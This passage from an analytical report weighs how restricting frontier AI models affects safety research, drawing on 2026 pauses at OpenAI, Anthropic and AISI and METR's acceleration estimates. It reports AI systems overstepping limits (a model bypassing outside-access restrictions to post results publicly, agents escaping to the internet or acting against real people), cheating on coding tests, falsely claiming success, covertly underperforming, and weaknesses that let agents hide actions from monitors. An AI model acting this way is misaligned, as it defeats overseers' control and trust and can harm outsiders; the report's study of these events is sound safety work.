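These scores measure the quality of an agent's work, not the time it saves a human researcher. Quality is also hard to judge in this field. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares automated explanations with published human ones on six tasks and concludes that apparent agreement can hide deeper problems with the evaluation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that current tools for examining a model's internals do not clearly help interpretability agents, and that some agents rely on the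 model's behaviour alone.

There seems to be no published figure for uplift (how many times faster research goes with a model's help) in interpretability or security work. OpenAI has used models to test its own containment, so they are evidently useful for this, but that doesn't show how much time they save.

Broader surveys don't separate out safety research. METR asked 349 technical workers about AI tools in early 2026, and their median self-reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR warns that the true figure may be smaller. It distinguishes value from speed because people can finish tasks faster without their work becoming correspondingly more valuable to their team. The median estimate among 130 research staff at Anthropic was about four times their usual output with Claude Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news's summary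 of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

### The newest model against its predecessor

The argument about false positives depends on how much faster safety research goes with the newest model than with the one before it. None of these figures measures that difference, and no study appears to have measured it for any safety task.

The closest comparison is on the interpretability test, where Claude Opus 5 scored 65.41 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, scored 62.57. The 2.84-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation across Opus 4.8's three runs, which was 5.42. A team that had to return to the older model might not notice much difference on this one task.

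Other evidence suggests faster improvement. gentic.news reports that Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next step in a research session with the human researcher's, and that Opus 4.5 made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview 64% in April 2026. If models are improving as quickly at alignment research, losing access to the newest one would hurt more in the open-ended work where agents are currently weak. But the comparison covered research sessions in general, and making the better choice more often doesn't translate directly into months saved.

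A much better model may speed up research only modestly, because people still do part of the work. Suppose experiments take up 60% of a project's time and human thinking and checking take up the other 40%. With a model that makes experiments three times as fast, the project takes 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6 of its original time. With a newer model that makes them six times as fast, it takes 0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5. A team that switches from the newer model back to the older one therefore keeps 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, of its speed, even though its experiments take twice as long.

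Human review has already become the constraint on Anthropic's programming work as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Most of the experiments described here did not use the newest model. Wen and colleagues published their results with Opus 4.6 in April, a month after Anthropic had polled its staff about Mythos Preview. Opus 5 was already out when Chen and colleagues reported their results with Opus 4.8. Because publication takes time, both teams may have started with the best model they could get. But agents that were no longer the newest still produced the strongest evidence for automated alignment research.

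Kirgis and colleagues had hoped to test a stronger model, Anthropic's Fable 5, but couldn't because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Opus 4.8 was no substitute, because they needed to study Fable 5 itself. This is a small example of a restriction on AI research hindering people who are trying to measure how good models are at it.

### Why unreliable research lowers the cost of delay

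So far, the loss from a restriction has been slower research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could lead a company to believe a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. That risk is a reason to discount some of the lost speed.

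They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Alignment research has many such tasks. A company can't safely find out whether a very capable model is misaligned by releasing it and seeing what happens, so researchers rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge what the results imply. Capabilities researchers usually have it easier because they can run a benchmark and see whether the score went up.

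Combining studies into an overall assessment can also go wrong, even if every study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each of which suggests that the next model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own). Suppose the company starts with even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper reports evidence that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of safety, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, they may provide little more evidence than one paper. The odds are then about 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 33%.

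Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues think the problem is probably worse with AI agents, because copies of one model have the same weights and training and are likely to make the same mistakes. Developers also train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people don't notice. Some errors may be unlike any a human would make, and a solution for superintelligence may depend on arguments that no human can follow. The volume of research also adds to the pressure on reviewers.

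In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes like these, but in alignment a company might deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error. Current models already give some cause for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Sabotage would make matters worse, and it may not be purely hypothetical. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an OpenAI misalignment report titled "Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks".

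This objection implies that a false positive does less harm, because a company loses only what the missing research would have been worth. Suppose a safety team can check 15 results a month, and it produces 30 with the newest model and 20 with the previous one. Going back to the older model would mean ten fewer results a month, but the team would still check 15. If the team would otherwise have relied on the unchecked results, and some were wrongly reassuring, losing them might even be an advantage.

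The discount shouldn't apply to everything. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because fixes can be tested with a benchmark instead of by a fallible human judge. Delaying that sort of research is a real loss, although the fixes still need testing on models and situations that the benchmark doesn't cover. Carlsmith would add that automated experiments could improve the methods people use to check research, which might raise the team's limit of 15 results. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that models trained on tasks with verifiable answers may become better at capabilities research than at alignment research, so each new model may help safety teams less than it helps capabilities teams.

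Some of the work needed to settle this dispute involves studying the newest model itself. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the records of a completed research project to see how well they continue it, and having one team hide errors in a set of papers while another tries to find them. If a restriction stops researchers from running such tests on a new model, the company will also learn later whether it could have trusted that model's research.

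## What the pauses of 2026 did to safety work

OpenAI paused some of its own work with its newest models several times in 2026. These pauses are the closest thing to a test of the argument's third premise, that a restriction slows safety research. Some safety work did stop, probably for days or weeks at a time, although OpenAI gave it priority when work resumed. The pauses also led to new safety research, some of which needed the restricted models. But OpenAI was responding to models' cyberattack skills and misbehavior, and none of the pauses resulted from a finding about AI research ability.

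### A long-running model that misbehaved

The earliest pause came before the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI had allowed limited internal use of a model trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model then misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. In one evaluation, staff told it to post its results only on Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's public instructions, got around restrictions on outside access and published the results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions.

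OpenAI withdrew access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training this model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. A new monitor followed whole sessions, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks acceptable. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

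The evidence for the improvement is fairly weak, because OpenAI graded its own safeguards and the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replays. Still, the company restored limited access several weeks before it published its account on 20 July, and by then it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

This pause doesn't seem to have set safety research back. OpenAI didn't say how long it lasted, but by its end the alignment team had new tests, a new training method and a new monitor. All of that work began with failures that came to light because people were using the model. If OpenAI had overestimated the model from the start and kept staff away from it, the existing tests would have kept missing those failures, and no one would have been working on them. Overestimating a model can therefore hide problems from safety researchers as well as slow their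 work.

### The halt after the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI stopped inference (running trained models) with its frontier models in its research clusters wherever the model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI, the rule depended on what the model could do in a given run, regardless of the research's purpose.

A rule like this directly affects automated safety research. The agents that Chen and colleagues used at Anthropic wrote code, trained small models and checked the results over and over. Similar agents in OpenAI's research clusters would have had to stop, while a researcher who only wanted to discuss an idea with a model might not have been affected.

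OpenAI restored a limited, more secure way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the workloads one at a time. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed changes first. OpenAI hasn't published how many of the workloads were safety research or how long they were paused.

The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. These measures mainly slowed capabilities research. They would also have delayed any alignment method that researchers could test only in a large training run.

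During the hold on the largest run, staff used smaller training runs and evaluations to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before starting the largest run, so the people eager to begin had a reason to help the safety teams finish their work. The company also began applying its main alignment techniques, including better detection of unsafe behaviour and training in honesty, at more stages of training.

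Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued as before during the pause, and OpenAI wrote in September that the pause "did not halt all research".

### Astra and the order of resumption

Of these pauses, only Astra's involved a designation. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day. Under its framework, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

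OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. The requirements covered isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection of the weights and more monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

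Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many workloads were still waiting, although safety and alignment work had priority.

The order in which engineers move workloads can greatly affect how long safety research waits. Suppose they need ten weeks to move everything, and safety research makes up a fifth of the work. If they choose workloads at random, safety workloads and others both wait five weeks on average. If they start with safety research, they finish moving it in two weeks, and the average safety workload waits one week. The other workloads then wait six weeks on average, one week longer than in a random order.

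In this example, safety research loses a week while capabilities research loses six. OpenAI hasn't published the real numbers, but if its priorities worked as described, the pause may have slowed capabilities research on Astra considerably more than safety research. The third premise would still be true, since some safety research was late, but the work that makes models more dangerous would have been delayed longer, at least inside OpenAI.

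OpenAI applied its strictest controls to all cyber-related workloads, whichever model they used, so some security researchers would have faced those controls even if they had gone back to an older model or never used Astra.

The extra monitoring will probably take more computing power from safety teams in the long run than the pause did. The overhead of roughly 20% applies to running the models but not to training them. If a safety project splits its computing budget equally between running such models and training, the same work takes 10% more computing power. On a fixed budget, the project can then do 100/110, or about 91%, of the research it would otherwise have done, which is equivalent to losing 33 days a year.

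Very little of this burden comes from the designation, though, because the August finding extended monitoring only to the tool-using deployments of Astra that OpenAI wasn't already monitoring. By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment of its frontier models that used tools, so the finding brought the extra monitoring forward by little more than three months.

### Eleven days in September

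OpenAI paused frontier training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access from an environment that should have had none. OpenAI said in a 23 October statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that the incident happened on 20 September and training resumed on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but that doesn't fit the 11-day pause OpenAI describes in its post, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

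This pause was broader than the one in August because it covered internal inference with OpenAI's frontier models as well as reinforcement learning. Of these cases, it came closest to a ban on internal use. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as pausing "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, so staff may still have been able to use them without tools.

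OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a general exemption for safety research. A safety team that needed the newest model with tools could therefore have lost up to 11 days. If it could go back to the previous model and work at 83% of its usual speed, as in the earlier example, it would have lost about two days' work. At two-thirds of its usual speed, it would have lost just under four. Researchers studying how the newest model behaves with tools couldn't use the previous model instead.

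One kind of safety research continued with OpenAI's best models. The company had teams of agents, running on its most cyber-capable models, look for weaknesses in the environments where it trains and tests its models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the agents' models as the company's "strongest models", so OpenAI seems to have made an exception to its pause for this work.

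According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that OpenAI had left connected for purposes such as logging. The company patched software, tightened its network restrictions and told outside suppliers about the flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in a widely used data compression tool, so some of the benefit went to people outside OpenAI.

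Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that tools built around the company's frontier cyber models had "secured us far beyond what we could have unassisted". He has an interest in saying so and gave no figure for the time saved, but the list of repairs makes his claim believable. This supports the second premise, that new models help with safety research, in at least one area of security.

OpenAI was testing whether its barriers would hold against its strongest models, so an older model would have been a poor substitute. A weaker model might have found no way past them, and the company might have concluded that the barriers were sound. A restriction on all uses of the newest models would have stopped this test or made it misleading, and staff would have had less information for their work on containment.

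OpenAI reports that its agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. That is reassuring only if the monitors work well. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. The Straits Times reports that one of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

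The pause led to continuing safety work at OpenAI. The company has reserved "substantial compute" for further tests of this kind and made them part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed. While training was still on hold, OpenAI also published its guidelines for those safety cases. They recommend testing containment with checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training), according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also call for unalterable records of agents' activity and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training has to stop. OpenAI may have been developing some of this regardless of the pause.

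Training resumed without live internet access. OpenAI built an "offline world" of saved web pages for its models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some evaluation presumably does need it.

### Safety tests that stopped at Anthropic and AISI

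Anthropic's pauses also affected safety testing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August 2026, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Pausing the environments would mostly have slowed capabilities research, but halting the evaluations stopped safety work directly, since developers use them to find out what damage their models could do.

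The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience. In August it reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened its controls on internet access, set up real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design. It resumed most evaluation work in the week of 1 October.

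The highest-risk evaluations had therefore stopped for at least about four weeks. Several AISI teams worked on the repairs with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and some of those people would presumably have been doing other safety work. AISI tests other organisations' models, so nearly everything that stopped was safety research. However, AISI paused because its own test had gone wrong, and no one had overrated a model.

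Stopping evaluations is a particular problem when a designation might be mistaken, because the company needs them to discover the mistake. With Astra, OpenAI kept testing after 7 August, promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations, and offered its testing partners advice on security. It reached a firm conclusion in 25 days. If OpenAI had also stopped these tests after its initial finding, a false positive could have lasted much longer.

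### From cyber pauses to AI research thresholds

Astra's designation was correct, so it isn't direct evidence of how much a false positive delays safety research. Even if the tests had cleared the model after those 25 days, OpenAI would probably have kept many of the restrictions, because it was also responding to the Hugging Face attack. A mistaken finding would therefore have caused only part of the delay.

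A restriction based on a false positive about AI research ability could last longer than OpenAI's cyber pauses. OpenAI could end those by improving its sandboxes, networks and monitoring, even if some questions about the models remained open. Better sandboxes wouldn't help a company find out whether a model can do its researchers' work. If the restriction depended on that question, staff might have to wait for new tests, a trial of the model's effect on productivity or months of data on the pace of research.

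There are also reasons to expect a shorter delay. In July and August, OpenAI was rebuilding environments that were already in use, and much of the disruption came from the rush. The next model it designates can start in environments that already meet the higher standard. A restriction based on AI research ability could also depend on the purpose of the work, so it could exempt safety research, whereas the July rule applied to anything that could run code.

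No one appears to have published a figure for the safety research lost in any of these pauses. OpenAI has disclosed how long two pauses lasted and the approximate cost of its monitoring, but its phrase "delays to frontier research" doesn't separate safety from capabilities. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. This is sometimes the only dollar figure available, and it covers an investigation that was itself security work.

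A better measure would be the number of safety workloads that stopped, how long each was paused, and whether its researchers could make progress some other way. OpenAI's engineers reviewed each workload individually, so the company probably has records of the first two.

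## What a missed designation costs and how likely it now is

A company that misses a designation avoids the delays that OpenAI's pauses caused. Its staff keep using the model, including to build the next one, and its safety researchers still have their best tool. The harm comes later, because the next models arrive sooner than anyone planned for.

### How a missed capability compounds

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a loop in which better models act as a larger and faster research workforce, and that workforce builds still better models. The loop can run quickly when the gains are in software, because a new model can start work almost as soon as its training ends, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

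The paper, whose 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, estimates how large this workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and a model generates about 500,000 tokens to do research that would take a person a working day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models.

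More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Chan and colleagues capture the balance in a quantity called r, the "returns to research effort". Once AI does all the research, their model gives the growth rate of software quality, A, as:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much progress extra research labour brings, β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and r is λ/β. If r is above 1, the growing workforce more than offsets the growing difficulty, and progress speeds up. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, it gradually slows.

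Chan and colleagues take their values from an analysis by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take around five weeks.

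Suppose a company takes twelve and a half months to notice that this has begun. If its software doubled in quality every 4.5 months, it would by then be about seven times as good as at the start. With the shrinking doubling times, it would be 16 times as good. If r were only 0.7 (say λ = 0.7 and β = 1), it would be about five times as good, and noticing late would matter much less.

The value of r is very uncertain. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so r could be below 1 in two of them. Computing power grew quickly in the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from that growth, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

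Chan and colleagues list three frictions besides diminishing returns. Researchers may run short of computing power for experiments or data for training. Some tasks may be hard to automate and hold up the rest. Some steps, such as training runs that can last three months or more, take a long time however clever the researchers are. The evidence on computing power is mixed. A software explosion looks impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has shown whether they do.

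These calculations also assume that AI does all the research, but Amodei says models still need people to help build their successors. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains so far are too small to set off an explosion, although newer systems are probably getting close. So a company that misses a designation today is not already in the runaway case. But if its pace has doubled, every six months it fails to notice adds as much new capability as a year did at the old pace.

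### Less time for safety research and weaker oversight

Faster capabilities progress leaves safety researchers less time, even if nobody restricts their tools. Suppose a safety team has two years of work to finish before a dangerous model arrives, and expects the model in two years. If AI doubles the pace of capabilities research without anyone noticing, the model arrives in one year. If the same tools make the safety team 1.5 times as fast, it completes 18 months' worth of work in that year and leaves six months' worth unfinished. To finish in time, it would have to work at least twice as fast as it originally planned.

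There is some reason to doubt that it would be. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. This fits the experiments at Anthropic, where agents excelled when working on failures that already had a benchmark.

The same paper describes an "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap because agents produce more code and experiments to check, while people lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot mistakes. It can also narrow the gap, since agents leave detailed logs and free researchers from routine work. A company that doesn't realise how much of its research AI is doing will probably be slow to notice the gap widening.

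The danger is greatest if the model is misaligned, because it could corrupt the training of its successors or break out of containment. Several of Anthropic's duties at the threshold, such as monitoring its development logs, guard against this. A missed designation postpones those duties unless the company adopts them anyway, as OpenAI has done with much of its monitoring. Chan, Winter and colleagues also warn that a company or state far ahead of others could escape the usual checks on its power.

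A late designation isn't necessarily a disaster, though. METR thinks Anthropic's models of 15 July may already have crossed the AI research threshold, but it agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR calls this an early warning threshold, and recognizing a few months late that a model has crossed it mainly leaves less time to prepare. How much that matters depends on how fast AI advances afterwards.

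### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

The best evidence of the current pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it let METR use its models for free.

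METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, and varied the analysis to see how much the answer changed. Anthropic had also published its own estimates in its system cards.

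| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |

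Of these figures, the 1.4 fits METR's conclusion least well. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case the acceleration is smaller than it looks, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

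METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is now moving at 1.9 times its earlier pace, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

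Employees gave much higher figures for their own productivity. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure staff had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight. They came from informal Slack polls, and a company speeds up by less than its individual employees feel they have.

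Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included METR's reasons for attributing the continuing acceleration to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they relied on redacted evidence. Even those who saw the evidence found it ambiguous, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's own team.

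The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's assessment at length in his newsletter, thezvi, notes that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR was biased towards a high number, although it doesn't make up for the missing evidence.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

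Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. It judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Boston 25 News).

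The system card for Opus 5.5 in September still put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. By the first week of November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra compared METR's public findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have met the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

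Cotra also worked out how much AI must help researchers for overall progress to double. In Anthropic's example, doubling means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a ninefold one. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one year.

Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally to research, so progress rises with the square root of labour when computing power for experiments stays fixed. Making algorithms improve three times as fast would then take nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the multiple, Cotra gives a range of four to nine, then raises it to perhaps ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. That is close to what Anthropic's staff reported, but both numbers are uncertain. The calculation starts from the doubling, so it isn't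 separate evidence that the doubling happened.

The case that Anthropic's threshold has not been crossed depends largely on the baseline. METR compared the past year with the average pace over the preceding nineteen months, while the threshold is twice the fastest pace Anthropic sustained without much help from AI. METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's best earlier pace was 1.2 times METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6. The index may also exaggerate real improvement, because it measures tasks that are easy to verify.

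Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, could also explain part of the change, rather than automated research. Epoch AI, a research institute, found faster progress on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently driven by reasoning models, whose trend was two to three times as steep as that of other models. Reasoning models arrived partway through METR's baseline period, so they may account for some of the contrast with the past year.

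The 95% interval on Anthropic's index runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Treated loosely as a probability distribution, it gives roughly a 40% chance, based on observed progress alone, that the pace on this index has more than doubled. The stricter baseline would lower that chance.

But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident in this view, which changed several times. If AI's contribution keeps growing, a pace of 1.9 will soon reach 2. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold under this forward-looking part of the test. Cotra was right about the company's status, though Anthropic gave a different reason for it.

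Anthropic has disputed the details of METR's findings more than their overall direction. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research (reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes would give competitors a roadmap. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

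Anthropic seems more prone to missing designations than to overrating its models, though the record covers only two reports. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. The report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and loosely framed questions, and its argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Anthropic's August report understated the pace again.

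### What this does to the cost of a false positive

Suppose a safety team would lose three months of work to a mistaken restriction. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has the capability, the expected loss from a false positive is 90% of three months, or 2.7 months. At an 80% chance, it is 0.6 months. A possible false positive should therefore count less against a designation as the capability becomes more likely.

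The safety team's total expected loss hasn't fallen, since a correct designation delays its work by the same three months as a mistaken one, but the company is now more likely to get protection in return. If the evidence is right that AI makes Anthropic's researchers several times as productive, and safety researchers share in that gain, taking the newest models away from them would also set them back further than it would have a year ago.

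If Anthropic now wrongly concluded that a model had crossed the threshold, the model would probably be close to it. Most of the plausible range for the company's speedup is above 1.3 times, and a company moving 1.7 times as fast as before already has much of the problem the threshold is meant to catch. Restricting its models would hold back safety research, but it would also slow a real acceleration, so the false positive would be less wasteful than one on a model that barely helps with research.

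These results may not apply to other developers, because METR measured only Anthropic. METR's highest figures depend on three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The figures describe Anthropic's overall pace on well-specified tasks, so they don't establish that any one model crosses the designation threshold.

Most of the evidence about OpenAI comes from the company itself. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI claims strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, while Chan, Winter and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. Even if OpenAI had sped up as much as Anthropic, its pace would only have doubled, far short of the fivefold pace in its definition of Critical. A Critical finding on that evidence would be much more likely to be a false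 positive, and it can halt development.

No comparable outside assessment of Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers appears to exist. Epoch AI's data cover several companies, but public benchmarks can't separate the effect of automated research from other causes, and they exclude models that companies use only internally. A false positive remains a greater concern for these developers because nobody outside can say how probable the capability is.

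## Weighing lost safety research against a missed capability

The argument's fourth premise is that safety researchers cannot make up the lost work in time. Whether that is true depends on how much a restriction also delays dangerous capability. The formula below shows when the extra time compensates for the lost work. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from the literature, and nobody has measured most of its quantities.

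### How much safety work a restriction adds or removes

Suppose a restriction lasts D months. With the newest model, safety research goes u times as fast as it would with no AI help, where u is the uplift. Under the restriction, safety research keeps a share s of that speed, and capabilities research keeps a share c of its own unrestricted speed. The delay pass-through, k, is how much one month of delay at the restricted company postpones dangerous capability anywhere. It is 1 if the danger is postponed by a full month and 0 if another developer reaches that capability on the original date.

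Without the restriction, safety researchers would do as much in D months as they could do in u × D months unaided. Under it they do only s × u × D, so they lose u × D × (1 − s). Meanwhile, capabilities research falls D × (1 − c) months behind, and the danger arrives k × D × (1 − c) months later than it would have. Safety researchers have full use of the model in those extra months, so they gain u × k × D × (1 − c). The gain minus the loss is:

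change in safety work = u × D × [k(1 − c) − (1 − s)]

If a model that doubles the speed of safety research is restricted for three months, u × D is 6. Under a blanket restriction that leaves everyone with 60% of their speed, safety researchers lose the equivalent of 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 months of unaided work, and capabilities research falls 1.2 months behind. If the danger arrives the full 1.2 months later, safety researchers working at double speed recover all 2.4 months. If it arrives only 0.6 months later, they recover 1.2 months, for a net loss of 1.2.

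Slowing safety research less changes the result a great deal. In the table's last column, safety researchers keep 90% of their speed while capabilities researchers still keep 60%.

| Delay pass-through (k) | Blanket restriction (s = 0.6, c = 0.6) | Safety research spared (s = 0.9, c = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change | Gain of 1.8 months |
| 0.5 | Loss of 1.2 months | Gain of 0.6 months |
| 0.25 | Loss of 1.8 months | No change |
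| 0 | Loss of 2.4 months | Loss of 0.6 months |

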